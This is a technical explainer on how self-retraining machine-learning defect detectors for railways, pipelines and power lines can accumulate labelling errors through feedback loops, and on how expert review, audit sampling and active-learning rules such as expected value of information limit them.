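# Expert review of labels and alerts in self-updating detection systems for infrastructure safety

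## How a detection system learns from its own alerts, and where experts come in

Operators of railways, bridges, pipelines and similar assets use sensors to look for defects. The sensors produce far more data than people can read, so software first picks out the places that look wrong. Some of this software uses machine learning, which means engineers fit a model to past examples, each labelled to show whether a defect was there, instead of writing rules for what a defect looks like. Some operators keep training the model after it enters service, partly on its own earlier output. Engineers and inspectors check some of the alerts and some of the training data from these systems. They cannot check everything, so what they choose to check, and how they check it, affects safety.

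In July 2026 a track-inspection system on a London North Eastern Railway (LNER) train in Britain flagged a possible rail defect, but the picture showed a snake crossing the track. LNER's communications director posted the picture on X, and Railway PRO's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* described the alert as a harmless false positive that disrupted no trains. For a detector that learns, what happened to the picture afterwards matters more than the mistake itself, but the article does not report it. Somebody may have deleted the picture, filed it as an example of sound track, or left it in the records as a defect.

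### From signal to stored label

The loop starts with a sensor. LNER monitors track with Automated Intelligent Video Review (AIVR), made by the Bristol firm One Big Circle. Network Rail's *Future Rail* (2022) describes an earlier version, a phone-sized camera on the front of a train. The newer version uses line-scan cameras under the train. Two LNER trains have carried it since January 2026 and together cover most of a network of nearly 1,000 miles every week, according to LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026). Operators often monitor pipelines and cables with distributed acoustic sensing, which turns an optical fibre into a long row of strain sensors. *FiLark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for such recordings, reports that one system with 6,000 channels and 1,500 readings a second produces about 3 terabytes a day. Software cuts a stream like this into signal windows,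 pieces short enough to judge one at a time.

The detector then gives each window a score that is higher the more the window resembles the defects in the training examples. Engineers set a threshold, and a window whose score reaches it becomes an *alert*, an item that the detector flags as a possible defect or hazard. Simpler systems apply the threshold to a measured quantity instead of a learned score. Rail Technology Magazine's *Plain line pattern recognition* describes a system that sends a joint between two rails to inspectors on the train for review once the joint's dip angle passes a set value.

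A real defect that the detector does not flag is a *miss*. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into alerts but also produces more false alerts. In its guide to software that helps inspectors recognise defects in manufactured parts, the standards body ASTM (2021) ranks a false alert as less critical than a miss, because a miss lets a bad part into service. Railway and pipeline operators have the same reason to set low thresholds, which produce many alerts, most of them false.

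In a *data review*, an expert checks the recorded signal or image without going to the asset. Railway-News' *Why Track Inspection Is a Safety Challenge* describes how engineers use AIVR to review track imagery and automated detections on a screen. Network Rail, which owns and maintains most of Britain's track, does something similar on its own inspection trains. In *Automation of infrastructure inspection & maintenance in Network Rail*, its head of track, Gareth Evans, described in 2021 a new algorithm that finds clamped rail joints and shows inspectors the images in which a clamp or plate is loose or missing. The inspectors verify the defect and grade its severity.

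A look at the picture was enough for the snake, but some cases need more. Evans gives the example of the running band, the strip of rail head that the wheels polish. If the band widens at one spot, the rail may have a vertical split inside it, but the picture alone cannot show whether it does. To find out, the operator needs other measurements or a *field check*, an inspection of the asset itself.

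The operator can store whatever answer comes back as the window's label. An *expert label* is one that a qualified person gave or confirmed. A *machine label*, called a pseudo-label in the machine-learning literature, comes from the output of the detector or another model and is used for training without expert confirmation. Machine labels are easy to overlook when they come from windows below the threshold. Nobody reviews these windows, so if the next training set counts them as sound, each one gets a machine label without anyone having decided to trust the detector on it.

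In the last step, engineers retrain the model on the old and new examples, and the new version scores the next batch of windows. Its alerts determine which windows the experts see next, and therefore which ones get expert labels. Li and colleagues designed their software to support this retraining. On the same screen where analysts label events, they can replay the detector's output, correct it and feed the corrections into the next version of the model. Wrong labels also get into the training data this way, and can lead to more wrong labels.

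### Frozen models, periodic retraining and continuous updating

Many detectors never take that last step while in service. A *frozen model* stays as it was when the operator deployed it. With periodic retraining, engineers collect labels for weeks or months, fit a new version and swap it in. With continuous updating, the model changes as labels arrive, possibly after each one, and new versions may go into use without anyone approving them.

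The regimes differ in how long a wrong label can exist before it affects the model. If someone labels the snake as a defect, a frozen model does not change. With periodic retraining, the wrong label is stored until the next training run, and a check of the stored labels may catch it. With continuous updating, the model learns from the label right away, so there is no time to check it first.

An *update* here means any change to a deployed detector's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), threshold or stored reference data, because all three affect what the detector flags. A manager who raises the threshold to reduce the number of alerts also changes which windows experts will see and label, even though the weights stay the same. Evans describes Felix, an Italian system that inspects railway switches and records laser profiles of the rails. Network Rail worked with the maker to give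 Felix a full set of reference data for British switch types. Replacing part of that set later could change the results without any retraining.

Frozen models and occasional new versions seem to be the norm in infrastructure monitoring, and continuous updating the exception, but the evidence comes only from standards and a vendor's description. There seems to be no count of systems in service. ASTM's guide covers only systems whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification, the formal demonstration that an inspection system does its job. IBM Research's *AI model discovers railroad defects before they're critical* describes a track-defect model, developed with the Norwegian rail manager Bane NOR, that customers receive already trained in a numbered software release. This is consistent with a model that changes only between releases, if at all. *Qualification of NDT Systems that Make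 Use of ML* (2021), from the European Network for Inspection & Qualification (ENIQ), treats inspection systems that use machine learning mostly like traditional ones. NDT is non-destructive testing, the examination of a part without damaging it. Qualification applies most naturally to a system that doesn't change afterward.

### One click, two jobs

The expert who reviews an alert decides whether to send a crew, slow the trains, look again next month or do nothing. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* (NDE, non-destructive evaluation, is another name for NDT) leaves responsibility for inspection outcomes with qualified people and their organisations, whatever the software contributes. If the operator retrains on reviewed alerts, the expert also supplies the label from which the next model learns. Often a single click on "confirm" or "reject" both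 opens or closes a work order and adds the inspector's answer to the training data.

An inspector can be right to send a crew and still give the system a wrong label. Suppose a missed defect costs an operator fifty times as much as a site visit. Sending a crew is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect is above 2%. An inspector who looks at a murky image and puts the chance at 10% is right to press "confirm". But if pressing it also stores the label "defect", labels stored in such cases will be wrong nine times out of ten.

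Recorded responses to alerts can also teach a model to miss real faults. LNER reports that in early 2026 AIVR detected a minor fault near Retford that could have grown, and that engineers repaired it overnight without delaying a train. An inspector might reasonably have left a smaller fault for the next planned maintenance and closed the alert with "no action". Treating "no action" as "sound" in the training data would then push the next model towards ignoring small faults. Evans describes a maintenance rule of this sort for cyclic top, a series of regularly spaced dips in the track. The work required depends on how many successive dips exceed the threshold and how severe they are, so a single dip may be real but need no repair.

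Keeping the answers apart takes little more than a second field in the record, so that one field holds the action and the other holds what the expert believes is there, preferably with a way to record doubt. The labelling screen in *FiLark* already has an optional confidence score and a review flag for each item. A separate field would matter even more if operators automated the action. Evans wrote that Network Rail's longer-term vision was to schedule certain forms of maintenance automatically from condition data. Fewer inspectors would then need to record decisions, and the labels those decisions used to provide at no extra cost would stop unless somebody paid for them separately.

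### Why the truth costs so much

Defects are rare. LNER also runs PANDAS, a system that watches the overhead wires from the roofs of trains. Since a wider roll-out in 2025, it has covered the whole electrified East Coast Main Line every day. By LNER's own count, in twelve months it led to the removal of 19 defects that might otherwise have gone unseen. The count leaves out defects that would have been found anyway, but it suggests how few confirmed examples a year of monitoring can yield. Fibre sensing has the same problem on a larger scale. Li and colleagues note that public datasets with a useful variety of signals typically hold a few thousand labelled events, whereas the collections behind machine learning's successes in earthquake research hold millions.

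Getting to the asset is expensive and, on a railway, dangerous. Evans lists deaths of track workers at Margam in 2019, Roade in 2020 and Surbiton in 2021, after which Network Rail faced enforcement action and sped up changes in how its teams reach the track. In its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) adds a series of near misses and another death, in Hertfordshire in March 2026, that it is still investigating. RAIB also stresses how much planning and supervision a safe line blockage takes. Reviewing data instead avoids most of this expense and danger. Engineers in Edinburgh completed a three-year vegetation inspection in two months by watching footage at a depot, and saved £55,000, according to Good News For The UK's *Network Rail engineers complete three-year vegetation inspection in two months* (2026). Footage shows overgrown trees clearly enough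 for engineers to assess them, but it does not show the inside of a rail.

Even a field check can give the wrong answer. Network Rail has moved more and more track work into closures and night shifts to keep workers away from trains. Its *Visual Track Inspections* (2019) acknowledges that inspectors see defects much less well at night, because of poor light and the shadows their lamps cast. A night inspection that finds nothing therefore makes a defect less likely but doesn't rule one out.

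Confirming an alert can take months. In 2019 Network Rail's camera trains worked on a four-weekly cycle, so the next picture of a doubtful spot could be a month away, and a slow crack may need several pictures before anyone can be sure of it. The model may have been retrained by then. Somebody also has to record the crew's finding against the window that raised the alert, or the first guess stays in the records as the label.

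*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, reports that true labels are often unavailable while a machine learning system is running, so operators watch for *drift* instead. Drift is a change over time in the data or in how the data relates to defects. New cameras that produce darker pictures cause the first kind. A new type of rail clip can cause the second by making a once suspicious shape normal. Both kinds can make a detector less accurate, but measuring drift doesn't show how many defects the detector has missed.

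Misses are the hardest case, because a fault that raises no alert gets no review and usually no visit. A driver reported the January 2026 fault in Cambridgeshire that preceded the Retford repair, and it caused more than 10,000 minutes of delay. LNER does not say whether AIVR had filmed that stretch beforehand, so the fault is not clear evidence of a miss. But a real miss would tend to be found in much the same way, late and from outside the system.

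### A month in numbers

The running example is a hypothetical network that produces 100,000 signal windows a month, 200 of which contain real defects. Its detector flags 90% of the defects and also raises an alert on 1% of the defect-free windows.

| | Defect | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

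*Recall*, the share of real defects that the detector flags, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. *Precision*, the share of alerts that are real defects, is 180 out of 1,178, or about 15%. The low precision comes mainly from rarity. If p is the share of windows with a defect, r the recall and f the share of sound windows that raise an alert, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

With p at 0.002, perfect recall would raise precision only to about 17%, while halving the false alerts would raise it to about 27%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.8% of windows correctly, compared with 98.98% for this detector.

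If crews visited every alert, they would make 1,178 trips to find 180 defects. Data review can bring that down to about 180 trips, provided the reviewers make no mistakes. The network's experts can review 1,500 windows a month, so checking every alert leaves 322 reviews. Those must cover second opinions on difficult alerts, extra labels for training, and any *audit sample*. An audit sample is a set of items, including unflagged ones, chosen by a known random rule to measure how well the detector performs. If the experts used all 322 reviews on unflagged windows, they would check about one in 307.

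The operator sees only the 1,178 alerts and, after review, 180 defects, not this full table. It would see almost exactly the same numbers if the network had 400 defects and the detector missed more than half of them. If the next training set labels all 98,822 unflagged windows as sound, 20 of those labels will be wrong. That is about one in 5,000, so a spot check would probably miss them. But those 20 windows contain a tenth of the month's defects, and the next model would train on them as examples of sound track.

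## How labelling errors grow from one retraining to the next

In the running example, 20 windows with real defects enter the training data labelled "sound". One such batch does little harm by itself, but the harm grows if it makes the next model miss similar windows more often, because that model's output then supplies labels for the model after it. Whether the errors fade, level off or keep growing depends mostly on how many labels come from sources other than the detector.

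### Three routes back into the training data

Self-training means training a model on labels that it produced itself. Its best-known failure is confirmation bias. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a window from a harmless weld a score of 0.51, and the system stores the window as a defect. The next training run pushes the score towards 1, because it has no other label for that window, and the detector becomes confident even though nobody has inspected the weld. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same scores to explain this step in medical models. The error can also affect other windows. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors moved to new surroundings, describes how noisy machine labels distort the features a model extracts from its inputs, which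 makes the next batch of labels noisier.

If the operator labels unflagged windows as "normal", any cracks the detector missed get that label too. The next training run then lowers the scores for those kinds of crack, which makes them harder to catch.

An operator could avoid this by leaving every unflagged window out of training. Labels would then exist only for windows the detector flagged, so the training data would contain no examples of the faults it misses. Adam and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ensign and co-authors that if a city allocates police only in proportion to the crime they discover, it eventually sends all of them to the district that had slightly more crime to begin with. Inspectors who check only alerts risk something similar. Railways also learn of faults from other sources, such as the driver who reported the Cambridgeshire fault, but such reports are few.

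### Evidence from hospital models

No published experiment seems to follow a rail or bridge detector through many rounds of retraining on its own output. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Adam and colleagues used about 31,000 intensive-care records to study models that predict death within 48 hours. They trained the models on data from 1996 to 1998, then updated them year by year and tested each version on the following year's patients. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the stored outcome to a death. This simulates a worst case in which staff act on every prediction, for example by moving patients to palliative care when they would have survived with treatment.

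The models got worse at predicting which patients would actually die, but a model like this can appear stable or even improved when tested against the corrupted records. A railway that tests new versions on labels from its own alert history could be misled in the same way.

Some design choices slowed the decline. Simple models declined less than deep networks when the false-alarm rate was 20%, because deep networks can fit wrong labels more closely. At 10%, the difference was unclear. In a separate test on income data, frequent updates did extra harm when old examples were dropped from the training set, but made no significant difference when they were kept. This is a reason to keep the original expert-labelled data in every training run.

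Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing wrong labels. In one, they corrected a random half of the wrong labels from a model with a 20% false-alarm rate. In the other, they set the threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate and corrected no labels. Both models started with about the same number of wrong labels, but the one with random corrections deteriorated less. Moving the threshold removes only errors near it, while random correction also removes some of the model's high-confidence errors.

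In these simulations, only false alarms change the labels. Adam and colleagues state that the results hold symmetrically if misses change the labels instead, but they don't simulate that case. For rare defects, the two kinds of error also differ greatly in number, with about 50 false alarms for every miss in the running example.

Correct alerts can also spoil training data. CHARTwatch, a model in use at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020, warns staff about ward patients who are likely to deteriorate. If staff act on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the record shows no deterioration, and retraining treats the warning as a mistake. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. The effect lowered the area under the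 curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up. Leaving out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may reduce the effect.

Infrastructure has the same problem if the label records whether the asset later failed. A crew that replaces a cracked rail after an alert prevents the break, so the alert would count as false in a training set that labels alerts by whether a break followed. Recording what the crew found avoids this. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research on how a model in use affects later models as well as itself. Repairs prompted by one detector could therefore also distort another's training data.

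Retraining is not harmful in itself. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model retrained every six months averaged an AUC of 0.893 over six simulated years, compared with 0.875 for one that was not retrained.

### How far expert labels hold the error down

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines how much human labels help when a model is also retrained on its own labels. In each round, the dataset gains m items labelled by people and k items labelled by the current model, and engineers train a new model on everything collected so far. In a monitoring system, experts would label the m items. The paper calculates how far a statistic, such as the share of items the model labels "defect", can move from its true value.

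Their result needs a condition that they call consistent calibration. For any labelling of the same inputs, a model trained on those labels must reproduce the statistic to within δ on average. If 5% of the training labels are "defect" and δ is half a percentage point, the model's own share of defect labels must average between 4.5% and 5.5%. If this holds, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, the error never exceeds

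(m + k)/m × δ

however many rounds follow. A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the error in the stored data has levelled off at B. A model trained on that data adds at most δ, so its labels are off by B + δ, while the expert labels are off by nothing. For B to stay the same, it must equal k(B + δ)/(m + k), which gives B = kδ/m. The model's own error is then B + δ, or (m + k)δ/m. With equal numbers of expert and machine labels the limit is 2δ. With four machine labels for every expert label it is 5δ.

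A model can break the condition by always choosing the likeliest label. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with two thirds of the pictures labelled "nurse". A classifier that picks the likelier answer labels every new picture "nurse", so the imbalance grows with each round of retraining. A classifier that labels a random two thirds of them "nurse" keeps the proportion steady. A detector with a fixed threshold acts like the first classifier, giving the same label to every window in an equally ambiguous group.

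In their experiments, δ had a large effect. They first trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures, half of them of dogs, then added 5,000 pictures in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures the classifier labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the new labels came from the classifier, and by 0.3 points when half did. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset grew tenfold.

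The feedback was far stronger in a task that included labelling the sex of people in photographs. In the categories Taori and Hashimoto tracked, 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model gave that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model gave it 97% of the time when 80% of the labels came from the machine, and 95% when half did. The extra human labels barely helped because δ was large from the start. In a third test, a text generator that searched for the most likely continuation went from 2.5 to 5.7 quotation marks per text in 13 rounds, which exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto think this happened because the generator was not guaranteed to meet the calibration condition.

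The theory also assumes that the inputs do not change. This is reasonable for photo tags, which hardly affect what people photograph, but not for a railway, where alerts lead to repairs that remove defects, and new cameras or a hard winter change the pictures.

The m items must also be a random draw from the same inputs as the rest. Alert reviews don't qualify, because the detector selected those windows. In the running example, only the 322 spare reviews could count towards m. If the operator trained on all 100,000 windows, (m + k)/m would be about 311. To guarantee that the share labelled "defect" stays within 0.1 percentage points of the true 0.2%, δ would have to be about three windows in a million. The real error could be much smaller than the limit, as it was for the dogs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

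### A recursion with numbers

A simpler calculation shows the effect of checking. Let e be the share of labels that the current model gets wrong. Before the next training run, experts check a random share v of the labels and replace the wrong ones, though experts themselves are wrong at a rate h. Retraining passes on a fraction a of the errors left in the data and adds b new ones. Then

next error = a[vh + (1 − v)e] + b.

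Suppose all errors pass through (a = 1), experts are wrong 2% of the time, each round adds one percentage point of new error, and the first model has a 2% error rate. These figures do not come from a real system.

| Share of labels checked | Error after 6 rounds | After 12 rounds | Settles at |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% | keeps rising |
| 10% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 12% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7% |
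| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% |

With a = 1, the error settles at h + b/v. If b is one percentage point, raising the share checked (v) from 10% to 20% lowers the error by five points, and raising it further to 50% lowers it by only another three. If the experts are perfect, h is zero and the error settles at b/v. Since v is m/(m + k), this is Taori and Hashimoto's limit with b in place of δ.

The operator can raise v by checking more labels or by training on fewer unchecked ones. Leaving the alerts aside, 322 random checks among nearly 100,000 windows make v about 0.3%. The formula then gives an error above 100%, so the checks no longer usefully limit it. If the operator trains on the 322 checked windows and only 644 unchecked ones, v is one third and the error settles at 5%. Windows of sound track are plentiful, so discarding most of the unchecked ones probably does little harm.

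The recursion assumes that each round replaces the whole label set, whereas many systems accumulate data. It also keeps b constant, although a new camera could raise b sharply for a few months. Finally, it assumes that experts make their mistakes independently of the machine, but experts who see the machine label first may accept some of its errors. If they check half of all labels and accept half of the machine's errors, on top of their own 2% error rate, the error settles at 8% instead of 4%.

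The most serious omission is how error varies by defect type. Because e is an average, it can be low even when the model has stopped detecting one type entirely.

### Where retraining settles

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks when repeated retraining stops changing the model at all. He splits the average label for each input into two parts. One is a stable signal that would be the same whichever model was in service, with strength α. The other follows the current model's score, with strength β. For an infrastructure detector, randomly chosen reviews and drivers' reports would feed the stable signal, while machine labels would feed β. Writing f* for the pattern in the stable signal and λ for a penalty on large scores, the update is

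next model = (αf* + β × current model)/(1 + λ).

Without a penalty, retraining settles only if β lies between −1 and 1, and at β = 1 it has no fixed point. The recursion behaves the same way when all errors pass through and nobody checks, which is why the first row of the table keeps rising. For positive β, any penalty λ above β − 1 makes the model settle on the stable signal's pattern, multiplied by α/(1 + λ − β), even if the signal is weak. The scores then rank windows in the right order but on a different scale, so engineers would have to reset the threshold.

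This result is more optimistic than Taori and Hashimoto's limit, which gets worse as expert labels become scarcer, partly because Hardt uses the whole population of cases in each round, so sampling noise never hides a weak signal. He also allows α and β to differ between inputs. In that version, the penalty reduces a window type's score to zero if its stable signal is zero, as happens when no expert, crew or driver ever labels a certain kind of crack.

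Engineers could use Hardt's equations to measure the feedback. If λ is zero and the scores change by 4 points at one update and 3 at the next, β is 0.75. This works only if nothing else changes between the updates.

A model that has stopped changing between retrainings may still be wrong. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected while the model is in use give no reason to change it. The experts' own mistakes also remain. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses retraining on a model's own output after a verifier has filtered it. The filter reduces random error in the early rounds, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's knowledge and biases. If a depot's inspectors all mistake a certain type of crack for a grease mark, more rounds of checking will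 teach the detector to make the same mistake.

A checker who accepts nearly every label adds little. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites a result in which an imperfect verifier's value depends on how often it accepts correct labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, accepted labels are no more likely to be right than rejected ones.

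### When one rare defect accounts for the misses

Suppose all 20 misses in the running example belong to one type of defect that occurs 24 times a month. The detector finds four of these and all 176 defects of other types, so overall recall is still 90%. But 20 of the 24 examples of this type, or 83%, enter the training data labelled as sound. The overall share of wrong labels is no higher than before, so the problem doesn't show up in either average.

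Whether these errors grow depends on the threshold. If the next model recognises these windows as a group, it will learn that about 17% of them are defects. With a threshold equivalent to a 50% chance of a defect, it flags none, and the following month all 24 are stored as sound. After a year, the records hold four correct labels and 284 wrong ones. With a threshold equivalent to 10%, the same model flags all 24. Experts then confirm them, and by the end of the second month 28 of the 48 stored examples are correctly labelled. A low threshold can thus let the system recover from its own misses, but it also produces more false alerts.

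It may not be enough if the defect looks like healthy track. If 1,000 healthy windows look similar, only about 0.4% of the look-alikes carry a defect label, and the 10% threshold would miss all of these defects. Random checks rarely help either. Using all 322 spare reviews on unflagged windows would find one of the 20 misses about every 15 months.

### Can a confidence threshold keep bad labels out?

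Many self-training methods keep only the machine labels that the model gives with high confidence, often above 0.9 or 0.95, and published results partly support this. In *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020), models retrained on a selection of their own predictions generally did better on unfamiliar data than models that were never updated. In *MAST* (2026), Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues trained a detector of animal sounds on one day of expert-labelled rainforest recordings. They then retrained it on its own confident detections in unlabelled audio, ending each round with further training on the expert labels. On other days at the same site, recall rose from 0.30 to 0.46, while precision fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On held-out recordings from the original day, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.63, but in a similar test on Spanish bird recordings, recall rose from 0.70 to 0.91. They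 ran only one or two rounds, so the results don't show what would happen after twenty.

A confidence threshold is a weaker filter when defects are rare, as they are in infrastructure. In the running example, a detector that had learned only how rare defects are would give every window a 99.8% chance of being sound. Every window, including all 200 defects, would therefore pass a 95% or even a 99% threshold.

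The filter also depends on scores that are accurate probabilities, and these can become inaccurate while the detector still seems to work. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years. The models still ranked patients well, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the actual rates. If the same happened to a rail detector, a cut-off of 0.95 that once let through 5% of wrong labels could let through many more, and a test of ranking alone would not reveal it.

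*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows that turning even well-calibrated scores into yes-or-no labels can bias later estimates made from those labels. The proof covers a single statistical regression, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a detector that retrains repeatedly. Detectors that first propose regions of an image and then classify them can also miss a defect at the first stage. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if the region with the defect is never proposed, no improvement to the classifier can recover it. A confidence filter on the classifier cannot catch these misses either, because it applies only to proposed regions.

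In the most direct test, Adam and colleagues measured how well three methods identified wrong labels that a model had created. On income data, dropping low-confidence items worked best but still performed poorly. On credit-risk data, none of the three methods beat random selection. Dropping low-confidence items can miss wrong labels because a model is often confident about its mistakes, especially after training on them.

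In the intensive-care simulation, the best remedy was to drop every new case that the model had predicted as positive, whatever its confidence. For misses, the equivalent is to leave out every unflagged window that no expert has checked. The only new examples of sound infrastructure would then be rejected alerts and the unflagged windows that experts had time to check and labelled as sound.

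## Choosing which alerts and labels experts check

If unflagged windows enter the training data only after an expert reviews them, whoever picks the windows for review also decides which unflagged windows the next model can learn from. Engineers can pick windows by a fixed rule, such as reviewing every alert, or use *active learning*, in which software picks the items whose labels look most useful for training. Some selection rules need only the list of alerts, while others need reliable probabilities, a measure of how similar two windows are, or the costs of repair and failure.

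### Every alert, or the least certain items

Checking every alert uses 1,178 of the 1,500 monthly reviews in the running example and leaves the 20 missed defects unreviewed. It also produces unrepresentative training data for the next model. About 15% of the reviewed windows contain defects, compared with 0.2% of all windows, and the defect-free windows reviewed are those that looked most like defects.

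An operator with too few reviewers for every alert, or with reviews to spare, has to rank the windows somehow. *Uncertainty sampling* puts the least certain first. A common measure is entropy, which for a window with probability p of a defect is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p, the detector's estimated probability of a defect, is 50%, and falls to 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. Labels for the windows with the highest entropy help the model set the boundary between sound and defective. But choosing windows this way misses confident errors, such as a type of crack that the detector scores near zero because of earlier retraining.

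*On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method for monitoring structures that also queries readings with a low likelihood under the current model, meaning readings unlike anything in its training data. This could catch a new kind of damage, but it would probably also pick up many harmless changes, such as the first hard frost or a replaced sensor.

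Ranking by uncertainty can also waste reviews on near-duplicates. A dirty lens might produce a hundred uncertain windows on one journey, all at the top of the list, when labels for the first few would have been enough to resolve the rest.

### Checking for variety

To avoid duplicates, software can group similar items and spread the checks across the groups. Benlliure-Jimenez, Penate-Sanchez and colleagues use this idea in WISCAS (Weighted Image Sampling from Calculated Scores), described in *An annotation assistant for monitoring the electrical grid using aerial images*. Their data are 60,000 helicopter photographs of 530 Spanish power lines, covering 17,517 km. Every tower must have a correct box around it, so experts review every image. WISCAS only changes the order of the images and how much work each one takes.

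Each round starts with a detector trained on the images finished so far. The software sorts images into 20 groups, mostly by their surroundings, and draws 10,000 unfinished images. It splits half of the selection probability equally among the groups and the other half in proportion to their size. A group that holds 100 of 40,000 images therefore has about a 2.6% chance of supplying the first pick, compared with 0.25% if selection followed size alone.

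The software picks 1,000 of these 10,000 images for the experts. Images on which the detector is most confident go to quick verification, where an expert answers yes or no. The confidence score is a geometric mean over the boxes in an image, so one doubtful box lowers the score of the whole image. The rest of the 1,000 go to full annotation, where an expert adds, deletes or corrects boxes. The software picks these by uncertainty, by how different the detected towers are from one another, and by the number of boxes, a proxy for the annotation work. An image with no detected tower never goes to quick verification. If experts accepted 80% of the quick-verification images in one round, 800 of the next 1,000 images go to quick verification.

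Verification saves a lot of time per image. By the timings that Benlliure-Jimenez and colleagues measured, confirming an image with three correct boxes takes about 0.7 seconds, and drawing the three boxes from scratch takes about 5.4. They used such timings to simulate the expert time needed for 40,000 images:

| Method | Expert time (hours) |
|---|---:|
| Draw every box by hand | 27.68 |
| Least certain images first, all fully annotated | 17.89 |
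| Random images, confident ones only verified | 12.15 |
| Images from varied surroundings, confident ones only verified | 11.60 |
| WISCAS | 10.24 |

WISCAS cut the time by 63%, but most of the saving came from confirming boxes instead of drawing them. Random selection with quick verification accounted for 15.5 of the 17.4 hours saved. Choosing varied surroundings saved about another half hour, and the remaining scores saved about 1.4 hours more. The uncertainty sampling version had no quick verification step, so its result is not a fair test of the ranking.

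Benlliure-Jimenez and colleagues warn that the savings may be overstated because they built the dataset through the same refinements that led to WISCAS. The first author also works for Aerolaser System, which supplied equipment and resources for the research.

The study is about finding towers, which are common and easy to confirm at a glance. Full review of the running example would take 67 times the experts' capacity, and a hairline crack may need much more than 0.7 seconds to check. Choosing images with varied surroundings doesn't help either if the crack lies on ordinary-looking track. Its image then belongs to a large group, and the equal split between groups makes it less likely to be picked than in a plain random draw.

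### Checking where the answer would change the decision

Unlike these rules, the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) takes account of what the operator will do with the answer. It is the expected cost of the best action available now, minus the expected cost if the operator could learn the true condition before acting. An operator should pay for a check only if its EVPI is higher than its price.

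Suppose a failure costs 100 and a repair, which always prevents it, costs 15. For an item with a 10% chance of damage, doing nothing has an expected cost of 10, which is less than 15, so the best choice without a check is to leave it. With a perfect check the operator repairs only if the damage is real, at an expected cost of 10% of 15, or 1.5. The check is therefore worth 8.5. At a 50% chance of damage, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50, so the operator repairs for 15. A perfect check lowers the expected cost to 7.5, and so it is worth only 7.5. In general,

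EVPI = min(100p, 15) − 15p.

| Chance of damage | Entropy (bits) | Best action without a check | Value of a check |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2% | 0.14 | Leave | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.47 | Leave | 8.5 |
| 15% | 0.61 | Either | 12.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Repair | 7.5 |
| 90% | 0.47 | Repair | 1.5 |

Uncertainty sampling would check the 50% item first and rank the 10% and 90% items equally. By decision value, the 10% item ranks above the 50% item, and checking it is worth more than five times as much as checking the 90% item. Decision value peaks at 15%, where leaving and repairing an item cost the same. If a check costs 7, it is worthwhile for items between about 8% and 53%. The operator should leave items below that range and repair items above it, without checking either.

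An average alert in the running example has a 15.3% chance of being a real defect, so with these costs a check is worth about 12.7. An average unflagged window has a 0.02% chance, and a check is worth less than 0.02, so a rule based on EVPI would almost never pick an unflagged window. But EVPI covers only the decision about that one window. It leaves out the label's value for training the next model and estimating the miss rate, so the operator has to set aside reviews for a random audit of unflagged windows rather than rely on EVPI to select them.

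The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If the true chance of damage is 10% but the detector puts it at 1%, the calculated value drops from 8.5 to 0.85 and nobody checks. Like uncertainty sampling, the rule therefore skips cases where the detector is confident but misses damage. Real checks are also imperfect. The formula overstates the value of a data review that cannot detect damage inside the rail, but the same calculation works if engineers add a model of how often inspections are wrong.

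### Two tests on structural data

Hughes and colleagues tested this rule, which they call risk-based active learning, on two datasets. The rule triggers an inspection whenever the EVPI of a reading's label exceeds the inspection cost. The system then adds the inspector's answer to the training data and retrains the classifier. They repeated each test 1,000 times and compared the results with those from the same number of randomly chosen inspections.

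The first dataset contains 11,997 artificial readings from a structure that deteriorates six times from undamaged, through minor and significant damage, to total failure. Half of the readings were used for training, and the classifier started with about a dozen labels. A repair costs 30 and an inspection costs 7. Early on, inspections chosen by EVPI improved decisions faster than random ones. Later they made decisions slightly worse, while random inspections kept improving them and eventually led to better decisions than EVPI did.

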